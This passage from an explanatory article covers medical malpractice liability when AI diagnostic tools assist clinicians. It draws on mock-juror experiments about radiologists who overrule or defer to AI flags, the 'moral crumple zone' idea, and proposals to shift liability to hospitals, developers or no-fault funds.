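| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The AI's result had a large effect on how people judged the radiologist, even though the scan was the same. This is partly reasonable, because a correct alert gave her an extra reason to look again. It is stranger that jurors were more lenient when they learned the tool's error rate, because a radiologist who knows that the tool sometimes misses bleeds has more reason to check its "normal" results carefully. Jurors may have taken the error rate as a sign that the bleed was hard to see.

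A second experiment tested whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors considered a case in which AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after.

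The patient was no better off in the second version, since the radiologist missed the bleed twice. The jurors seem to have credited her for forming her own opinion first. Hospitals may adopt this order because it looks better in court, but it takes more reading time, and its effect on accuracy is still uncertain.

In two 2026 studies, Choi, Kim and colleagues looked at the hospital's responsibility instead of the doctor's. Cambridge Judge Business School describes the research in *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. In the first study, people held the hospital more responsible for an injury involving AI than for the same injury involving only a human doctor, and said they were more likely to take legal action.

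The second study compared ways of dividing the work between the AI and the doctor. Either the AI did the main task with little oversight, the AI went first and the doctor reviewed or built on its output, or the doctor combined the AI's input with her own independent assessment. People held the hospital significantly less responsible and were less likely to say they would complain when the doctor made her own assessment.

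In all these studies, people read short descriptions of invented cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do, so a radiologist who knows these results has good reason to accept an AI flag she thinks is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the mock-juror researchers, told Penn State that "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". He added that deferring to AI for this reason can cause patients needless tests and anxiety.

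How much this matters depends on the illness. Suppose a radiologist thinks 1,000 flags are false, but 20 of them are real bleeds. If she orders another scan for everyone, she will find one bleed for every 50 scans, which may be well worth it. The same caution about thyroid nodules could mean 50 biopsies for each cancer, and many thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient.

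### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

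Several writers object that medical AI places too much responsibility on clinicians. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in the BMJ in May 2026 that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and have to catch errors in systems they can't see inside. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers in York and Bradford, warns that clinicians' role can shrink to a "sense check" while the law still holds them accountable for the whole decision.

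There is good evidence that reviewers often lack control. Radiologists in the German screening study spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal. In the last phase of Utah's pilot, a physician's name can appear on a prescription she has never seen. State laws that require insurance denials to be made by a doctor could also leave her to take the blame for a decision she had little control over, if her employer gives her no time to read the file.

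There is less evidence that these reviewers take the blame when the machine fails. Slightly fewer mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI also missed the bleed than when they heard nothing about AI. They were harsher on the radiologist when the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. So the experiments show a danger more like the one in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, in which a doctor who trusts her own judgement risks liability if the algorithm proves correct. But half of the jurors still sided against the radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, and the study didn't let them blame the developer instead.

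### The case for keeping clinicians answerable

Someone still has to explain the decision to the patient. Berz argues that AI may change where a judgement comes from, but the doctor must still be able to justify it in terms other people can understand. She fears that if nobody settles who is accountable, real authority could move to opaque systems built around commercial incentives. Developers are also far from the patient and, unlike the doctor, have no professional duty to put that patient first. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors against claims, similarly describes clinician sign-off as a way to bring in human judgement, context and accountability.

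Holding reviewers responsible may also make them check more carefully. A radiologist who faces no consequences might approve every scan without scrutiny, and the hospital might stop asking whether she was checking. It is also fair to hold her responsible when she had the time, training and authority to catch an obvious error and didn't bother to look.

These are good reasons to make the doctor explain herself and to discipline her if she was reckless, but weaker reasons to make her the main source of compensation. The threat of a lawsuit can make her look more carefully, but she would still have only 15 seconds and the same software. It may also make her defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having her check.

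### Other ways to divide liability

Reformers mostly want to move liability away from the individual doctor, but they disagree about where it should go.

W. Nicholson Price II would first have regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, supported by training and continued monitoring, The Regulatory Review reports. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool that can work without constant supervision. The Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which Pakenham-Walsh excerpts, would shift liability to the organisations that design and deploy AI. Berz mentions Phillip Morgan's proposal for a statute creating vicarious liability for AI, so that an organisation could be liable for its software much as it is for an employee. She also cites Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would divide liability according to each party's control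 and contribution to the risk. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation might suit areas where nobody can trace the cause.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, within a limited role | She answers only for errors she could realistically catch | Someone else has to pay for the rest |
| Hospital | It chooses the tool, trains staff and decides how long each scan gets | It pays for faults that only the developer can fix |
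| Developer | It can correct an error in every hospital at once | It can't control how hospitals use the tool |
| Everyone, in proportion to their contribution | It matches payment to responsibility | Experts may argue for years over the percentages |
| No-fault fund | The patient gets paid without proving who was to blame | Nobody has much reason to prevent the next injury, unless contributions rise with harm |

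In the case of the missed bleed, the hospital seems the best party to pay first. The woman knows which hospital treated her, and she wouldn't have to work out whether the radiologist or the software was more at fault. The hospital is also well placed to prevent the next injury. Suppose a yearly audit of the tool costs €50,000 and would prevent one €2 million injury every 20 years. The expected saving is €100,000 a year, so a hospital that pays for injuries has a reason to run the audit. It has much less reason if a doctor's insurer pays instead.

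The hospital would then need to recover money from the developer when the software was at fault. The EU directive stops a contract from limiting what the developer owes the patient, but it appears to leave the hospital and the developer free to divide the cost between themselves. A large developer could still insist on a €100,000 cap on what it repays the hospital, and a small hospital might have to accept it. Lawmakers could forbid such caps for injuries caused by software defects, which would give developers a strong financial reason to fix those defects.
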